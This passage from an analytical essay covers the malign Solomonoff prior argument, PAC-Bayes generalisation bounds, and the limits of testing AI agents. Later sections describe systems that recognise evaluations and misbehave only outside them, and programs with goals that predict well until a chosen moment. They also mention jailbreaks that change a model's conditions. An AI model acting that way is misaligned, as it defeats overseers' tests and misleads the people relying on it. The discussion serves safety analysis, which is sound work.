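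This reply removes the need to describe the switch, but the program still has to locate the learner. Each program prints only one sequence, so to influence a million learners with different data, the beings have to write in a million places, and a program that reads one of them needs about 20 bits to specify which. Xu expects the beings to care only about learners whose reference machine gives their universe a short program, between one in a million and one in a billion, and only about important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these restrictions save about 30 to 40 bits, but Xu's fractions are rough guesses.

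The honest program has to find the learner too. It needs the laws of nature, the initial state of the universe and a pointer to the sensor that supplies the data, and that pointer could be long. Xu compares the beings' universe to a shortcut in a clumsy programming language where the user has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to type one command that passes the rest of the text to an ordinary interpreter. Similarly, a universe full of beings who look for learners could be a shortcut to the sensor.

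Xu also compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes with the million or so bytes that a learner would have when making an important decision. This comparison makes the length of the beings' program seem less important than it is, because the honest program compresses the same million bytes and only the difference in length between the two programs matters.

### What an advantage of 20 bits does

Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits, the beings' program has 980, and both have fitted every observation so far. The odds still favor the beings' program by 2<sup>20</sup> to 1, or about a million to one. If the beings now print a different bit from the honest program, and we ignore all other hypotheses, the learner gives the honest program's bit a probability of just under one in a million.

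| How much shorter the beings' program is | Odds in its favor | Learner's probability for the honest bit | Learner's loss if the honest bit comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 bits (it is longer) | 1 to 1,024 | 99.9% | 0.001 bits |
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% | 20 bits |

The honest bit eliminates the beings' program, but another program of this kind may take its place. The regret bound against the honest program is 1,000 bits, which allows up to 50 errors of this size.

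A 20-bit difference in the other direction would cut the beings' influence to one in a million. The argument therefore depends on which of two lengths is shorter, but nobody can calculate these lengths, and they vary with the reference machine.

If the beings' program exists, then by the mixing lemma some universal prior gives it a weight of 0.999, however long it is, and that prior is malign. But if the honest description is deterministic, the lemma also yields a universal prior that gives that description a weight of 0.999, leaving at most 0.001 for all other programs combined, including any that contain such beings. So nobody can prove that every universal prior is malign in a world of this kind. The claim has to be about "natural" reference machines, which nobody has managed to define.

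The odds provably stay fixed while both programs fit the data, and the regret bound provably permits the resulting error. It is conjecture that such beings arise in short programs, that they would want to interfere, and that their program is shorter than the correct one on a machine we would choose.

### Would anyone interfere?

Xu discusses several reasons why the beings might fail or not try. They may not be able to control the simplest places to read a universe's output. For instance, if the program reads one cell from the first tick, it outputs a great deal before any life evolves. Christiano answers that simple places don't help the honest program either, because they don't contain our sensor. Simulating other universes would also take resources that the beings could use for themselves, but Xu thinks one large effort might be worthwhile because it could influence many universes.

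Beings with opposite aims might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that weight halves with every extra bit of program length, so one simple universe could dominate, and that a hundred equally simple civilizations could each interfere with a probability of 1%. If all the beings did interfere, cancellation wouldn't restore honest forecasts. With half their weight on 0 and half on 1, the learner would forecast about ½, even if the honest program predicted the bit with certainty.

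Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes an earlier, more fundamental doubt. If the universal prior is a sound way to weigh hypotheses, and it gives a lot of weight to simulators who will interfere, then perhaps we should expect interference too, in which case the learner has made no mistake.

Wyeth came to think there is a mistake, because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that a learner inside the world is doing the predicting. Its data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to point to a planet with a learner on it. Simulators who care only about influencing decisions would simulate only places with decision makers, so their program doesn't need most of those bits.

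The question is then whether describing the simulators' universe takes more bits than it saves. Suppose only one in 2<sup>60</sup> equally simple places in our universe contains a learner, so the honest program needs 60 bits to point to one. The simulators' program is 20 bits shorter if their universe takes 40 more bits to describe than ours, but 20 bits longer if it takes 80 more. Wyeth doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, but doubts that the extra description could take many more bits than it saves, since intelligence is easy to describe in a universe full of intelligent life.

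In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai suggests that a trillion simulations of our world would far outweigh the real one. But each program still has to specify a single simulation. Doing so by number takes about 40 bits, which cuts the weight of each simulation to about a trillionth. Together, the trillion simulations weigh about as much as one simulation that needs no number.

Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. The simulators' universe must be simple, and life must evolve there without help and fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. The inhabitants need huge computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they will never visit, and they may have to coordinate with simulators elsewhere. The learner also gains evidence against interference whenever a crucial moment passes without it. Wyeth reasons that crucial moments have short descriptions, so they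 must become rare. Of the first billion steps, at most about one in a thousand can have a description shorter than 20 bits. The learner should therefore eventually conclude that nobody will interfere, but the possibility of interference could affect its forecasts for many years first. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### Probabilities or stakes?

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument does not depend on the universal prior. In Matolcsi's story, humans ask an honest forecaster whether their president will later approve of going to war with a neighboring civilization or of giving in to its demands. The forecaster reasons that simulating such moments takes little compute, so it is probably in one of many simulations. It also reasons that the most likely simulators would favor the neighbors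 and show it a satisfied president if the humans gave in, so it forecasts that the president will approve of giving in. In Christiano's version, a single simulation in a place with a very short description replaces the many simulations.

According to Matolcsi, the humans' main mistake was asking for a probability instead of weighting each possibility by what depended on it. Suppose the odds are a million to one that the forecaster is in a simulation, but a billion times as much depends on the decision if it is not. The real case then deserves a thousand times as much weight as the simulated one. This weighting would correct the decision even if the forecasts stayed the same. However, the users would need a separate forecast for each case and would have to estimate the stakes themselves, since neither log loss nor a regret bound takes stakes into account.

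In 2022, Charlie Steiner tried to show with rough estimates that the prior isn't malign, but concluded that it is. Steiner estimated that specifying the laws of our universe might take a few hundred bits, while picking out a particular observer might take about 100 million. If few people used a universal prior, simulators who looked only for those people could avoid most of those 100 million bits. If everyone used one, the simulators would need as many bits to pick out an observer as the honest program does, and would lose their advantage. The first person to consult a perfect Solomonoff predictor about something important would therefore be in the most danger.

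Steiner still thinks the problem hardly matters, because nobody has such a predictor. Approximations that can't run a universe full of simulators don't receive their messages, and working out what the simulators would want is very hard without running that universe. This is a good reply to the story about simulated universes, but it doesn't cover faster programs that predict well and then fail.

### Limiting the running time

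The mixture of 20-bit programs with a million steps each can't simulate a universe long enough for life to evolve, but it can't run an honest simulation of our universe either. The *speed prior* is less strict because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that takes 10<sup>60</sup> steps gets a penalty of about 199 bits. Slow honest programs are penalized too, so it isn't clear which side gains. Xu thinks a universe with very fast inhabitants might still have the advantage, and *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also expresses doubt that the speed prior would solve the problem.

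Time-limited induction has an error bound. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq starts with a learner that gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length. Simple predictors still have an advantage because more programs compute them. If a predictor needs only 100 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the other 900 bits can be anything, so 2<sup>900</sup> of the 2<sup>1000</sup> programs compute it, which gives it 2<sup>−100</sup> of the total weight. The usual bound on total expected error holds if the true source's program fits within the length limit. Bushnaq proves a weaker bound for a version that a computer can run.

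Two commenters under Wyeth's post disagree about whether such a bound excludes malign hypotheses. The first recommends induction with limits on length and running time, because its total error exceeds any efficient predictor's by at most the length of that predictor's program. The second replies that the limits would usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis, so the search would select whatever fast program predicted well, and that program might itself be a learner with goals. When the first cites the error bound as protection, the second answers that a program with goals can also predict very well on average and choose when to make a false prediction. The second offers about $400 for a post explaining why the bounds would rule this out. The first repeats that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data, and the second agrees but notes that a few well-timed errors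 fit within it.

The second commenter is right about the bound. Its proof uses only the weight of the efficient honest predictor and assumes nothing about the other programs, so the bound doesn't rule out a program that agrees with the honest one until a chosen step. The first commenter is right that the learner can't keep making such errors, but this helps only if the learner and its users survive the early ones. Neither commenter shows how much weight a program with goals would have in a time-limited prior, so the danger from such a program remains a conjecture.

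Some theorems limit the probability of a bad event directly. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator but deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help. One way to do this is to give each action the lowest probability any leading hypothesis gives it. If one hypothesis gives "brake" 0.9 and "accelerate" 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the learner brakes with probability 0.2, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.7. The theorem guarantees that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in control, its probability is limited with the learner in control, while requests for help become rare.

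The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator has positive weight in the prior, but the size of that weight also matters. Suppose a malign hypothesis has a 20-bit advantage over the honest one, and the learner considers only hypotheses with at least a thousandth of the total weight. The honest hypothesis then has less than a millionth of the total, so the learner ignores it and takes the harmful action without asking.

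## What testing adds and what it assumes

Nobody can calculate how much weight a universal prior gives to an honest hypothesis, but a tester doesn't need to know it. The tester runs the learner on many cases and counts the failures, whatever prior or reference machine the learner uses.

Suppose a system completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is below 5% whenever *p* is above about 0.03%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a limit of about 3/*n*. The 95% describes the testing method, which gives a system that fails more often than the limit at most a 5% chance of passing.

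This limit assumes that the developer chose the system before the test. Suppose a developer runs the same test on 1,000 versions, each with a failure rate of 0.05%. Each version has a 0.7% chance of a clean record, so about seven will pass. To keep 95% confidence after choosing among 1,000 versions, the developer has to raise the limit to about 0.1%.

### Where the later cases come from

The calculation also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the trials. Sometimes the tester can ensure this. Suppose a hospital wants a system to classify a million old patient records. The hospital checks the system's results on 10,000 records picked at random and finds no errors. If there were 300 or more errors in the full million, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all. This conclusion depends on the random choice and requires no assumption about how patients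 resemble one another.

Next year's patients are not in the archive. They may have a new disease, or the hospital may buy a different scanner. To apply the result to them, the hospital has to assume they will resemble the earlier patients in the ways that affect the system's performance. Hume argued that experience can't justify this assumption, and a larger sample from the archive doesn't support it any better.

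If no event's probability differs by more than *d* between the old cases and the new ones, the failure rate on the new ones is at most 0.03% + *d*. For example, if 1% of next year's patients are of a kind missing from the archive, the limit rises to 1.03%. We can't estimate *d* from the test, because it includes no cases from next year.

### Can a record of success justify a bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learning method's past success, even on thousands of different problems, can't by itself justify the method's bias. Suppose there are *N* problems, each with an unknown function from *n* inputs to *k* outputs, and the learner has seen the complete functions for the first *m*. The remaining functions can then be chosen in *k*<sup>(*N*−*m*)*n*</sup> ways, and each of the *k<sup>n</sup>* possible functions comes next in exactly *k*<sup>(*N*−*m*−1)*n*</sup> of them.

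The proof numbers every function and treats the series of problems as one large function that maps each problem's position to the number of its solution, so the counting argument for a single unknown function also applies to the series. With 19 inputs and 19 outputs, there are about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> possible functions. Even if the first thousand problems all had straight lines as solutions, each of these functions would be the next solution in equally many continuations.

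As before, the count gives every possibility equal weight, and real problems may be different. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they are very different. Suppose someone labels a million pictures by tossing a coin. Listing the labels takes a million bits, and with 99% probability no classifier with a 10,000-bit program could shorten the list by more than about 1%, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most of the lists became much shorter, even counting the bits needed to describe the network.

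Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a network's bias suits data it wasn't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A bound on their error that depends only on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to their actual test error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data and neural networks both tend toward low complexity, and that no-free-lunch theorems shouldn't count against using one general learner for many tasks.

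Ebtekar and colleagues say they don't disagree, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". They think the argument returns to the question of why we can infer anything about the next problem from past ones, since it rests on past success.

The two papers mostly address different questions. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that the datasets people have collected are nothing like random ones. The choice of language hardly affects that finding, because a few thousand extra bits make little difference to a list of a million labels. If we already expect new datasets to resemble old ones, as almost everyone does in practice, we can use the finding to choose which kind of learner to use. But it doesn't justify that expectation to someone who doubts it, and Ebtekar and colleagues are right that no further experiment of this kind could.

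### Bounds that combine a prior with data

PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, provides guarantees that use a prior and a sample together. The simplest version assigns each possible classifier *h* a prior weight of 2<sup>−*L*(*h*)</sup>, where *L*(*h*) is the length in bits of a code for *h*. As in Solomonoff's prior, the weights add up to at most 1.

For one classifier chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on *n* independent examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most *e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>. Suppose we accept a total probability δ of being misled, and divide it among the classifiers in proportion to their weights. Setting *e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup> equal to the share δ2<sup>−*L*(*h*)</sup> and solving for ε gives

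$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where *R*(*h*) is the true error rate and *R̂*(*h*) is the rate on the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all the classifiers at once, so we can choose one after seeing the data and even train it on the same examples.

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of 100,000 training examples wrong, and δ is 5%.

| Length of the classifier's code | Amount added to the training error | Limit on the true error rate |
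|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 5.9 points | 10.9% |
| 10,000 bits | 18.6 points | 23.6% |
| 1,000,000 bits | 186 points | None below 100% |

The prior here divides up the allowed risk of error, and nobody has to believe that short classifiers are more likely to be right. A poor choice of reference machine weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. If another machine lengthens the 10,000-bit code by 1,000 bits, the amount added to the observed error rises from 18.6 to 19.5 percentage points. The user can measure the length of the classifier's code, whereas Solomonoff's bound depends on the length of the true source's program, which the user can't find out.

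But whoever chooses the prior must do so before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could take a classifier that has memorised all 100,000 examples, build it into the reference machine and give it a one-bit code. The formula would then put the classifier's true error rate below 0.5%, even if it got every new case wrong.

The same formula applies to choosing among many tested systems. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples. With equal weights, the formula gives 99% confidence that the chosen model's true error rate is at most 2.4 percentage points above its validation error (they give the looser figure of 3.4). For a single model chosen in advance, the limit would be 1.1 points.

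Sterkenburg notes that no-free-lunch results depend on what counts as successful learning, and don't apply if the standard is weak enough. The formula sets such a standard. It holds for any distribution, but only limits how far the true error can exceed the measured error. If no short classifier fits the data, the measured error is high and the bound is useless. The prior determines which classifiers could get a good bound, but whether any of them does depends on the data.

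### Language models and safety classifiers

For a long time, these bounds gave no information about large neural networks because the networks' codes were too long. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an informative bound for a neural network in 2017, which is where the history in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) starts. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They proved that a version of GPT-2's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 96.17% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that results like this required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance.

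Finzi and colleagues count individual tokens as data instead of whole documents, which makes *n* far larger. In their worked example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and is encoded in 3 bits per parameter. Its expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above its training loss of about 2 nats. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) get a stronger result in *Requential Coding*. They train a student network on samples of its own text, selected by a teacher network trained on real text. The student's code only has to record these selections, so it stays short when the two networks already make similar predictions, however many parameters they have. For a student with 247 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time, the certified gap is 0.26 nats per character. Characters carry less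 information than tokens, so this isn't directly comparable with the 1.8 nats. The certificate covers the student, not the teacher. Producing the code could take an impractically long time, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without producing it.

The token-based bounds limit the model's average loss over contexts that occurred in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh. They therefore show that the model hasn't merely memorised which token followed each passage, but they don't cover passages outside that text. The weaker bound for GPT-2 does cover new passages, provided they come from the same source.

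Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify something closer to a safety property: the error rates of language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. Their method leaves the original judge unchanged and encodes only a small adjustment to it, which can take as little as 80 bits for one 8-billion-parameter model. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled responses, the certified error rates range from 16.9% to 22.6%.

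With that many examples, an 80-bit adjustment adds only about one percentage point under the simple formula, so most of the certified error is error the judges actually made. Judges fine-tuned with LoRA, a standard method, had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower on test data, but their adjustments took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and the bound guaranteed nothing. A user who relied on certificates alone would therefore choose the less accurate judges. With plenty of labelled examples, the user could instead set some aside as an ordinary test. The compression bound is more useful when labels are scarce, because the same examples can serve for both training and certification.

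*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a similar prior for models that learn from rewards on tasks with checkable answers. This prior also encodes only the change from the original model. In both cases the original model is in effect part of the reference machine, so it must not have been trained on the certifying data. If the web text it was trained on included a public benchmark used for certification, the proof no longer applies, and an outside user may have no way to check whether it did.

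Researchers still debate whether compression explains why large networks do well on new data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only the training run. It is the total loss from predicting each batch of labels with a network trained on the earlier batches, minus the final network's loss on all the labels. On two standard image collections, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. It could be a useful warning sign when no data can be spared for a test, but results from two image collections are weak evidence about language models, let alone agents.

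### Testing an agent before it goes to work

Lamb and colleagues' certificate applies only while the judged model, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts stay the same. Users of an agent change most of these all the time. Even careful attempts to reproduce the same conditions can fail. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and others collected new test images for well-known benchmarks. The study found that image classifiers did worse on the new images, probably because these differed slightly from the old ones.

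An agent's actions also affect what it sees next, so the independent trials are whole episodes, each with a fresh start. Ten thousand one-hour episodes do not test what the agent does in its second month, after it has filled a company's files with its own notes. A low average failure rate also doesn't rule out many failures at once. If a million deployed copies of an agent share a flaw that a particular software update triggers, they may all fail on the same day.

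Rare failures are hard to find by sampling. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of a clean record over 10,000 trials, but over a billion uses it will fail about a thousand times. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take three million clean trials. Testers can do better if they know which situations are dangerous. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which puts its failure rate in emergencies at about 0.3% or less. If one use in 10,000 is an emergency, failures in emergencies affect at most about three uses in ten million. But this estimate relies on the testers knowing from another source how common emergencies are, and on their having thought of the right ones to simulate.

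A test is least informative if the system can recognise it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a "saferous" system, which is safe in training but dangerous once some condition changes. Such a system would pass every test in which the condition still holds. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by changing such a condition. The condition could also be that the situation looks like an evaluation.

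Suppose an agent recognises 99.9% of test episodes as tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10% of all other episodes. It has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 test episodes without a failure. The limit of 0.03% is correct for episodes like those in the test, where the true failure rate is 0.01%, but not for ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test and the rate is 10%.

One remedy is to sample from real use, as the hospital did with its archive. If reviewers pick 10,000 of last month's episodes at random after the agent has finished them, the agent can't have behaved differently in the ones they picked. But any harm has already happened by then, the reviewers must be able to recognise failures, and the result covers only last month.

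### What each kind of evidence can find

A test can find faults that an optimality theorem doesn't rule out. The agent with the dogmatic prior, which always pulls the arm that pays 0.3, is optimal under its own prior and satisfies every theorem about AIXI. A tester who gives it a second arm that pays 0.9 and watches 1,000 pulls will see it keep choosing the worse arm. A test also examines the program as built, including its bugs and shortcuts.

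A theorem can cover data that nobody has collected. The regret bound for a mixture predictor holds for every possible sequence, including those an opponent designs after reading the predictor's code. No finite test could establish this. A proof can also show that a goal is impossible. Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence, so no test is needed to reject a developer's claim that a computable predictor can learn them all.

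Some faults can escape both testing and the regret bound. The rigged learner that predicts a zero after a million ones would pass any test on shorter runs of ones, because it predicts those at least as well as an ordinary learner. The regret bound also allows its one bad forecast. To discover the fault beforehand, someone would have to inspect the learner's weights or happen to test it on a run of more than a million ones.
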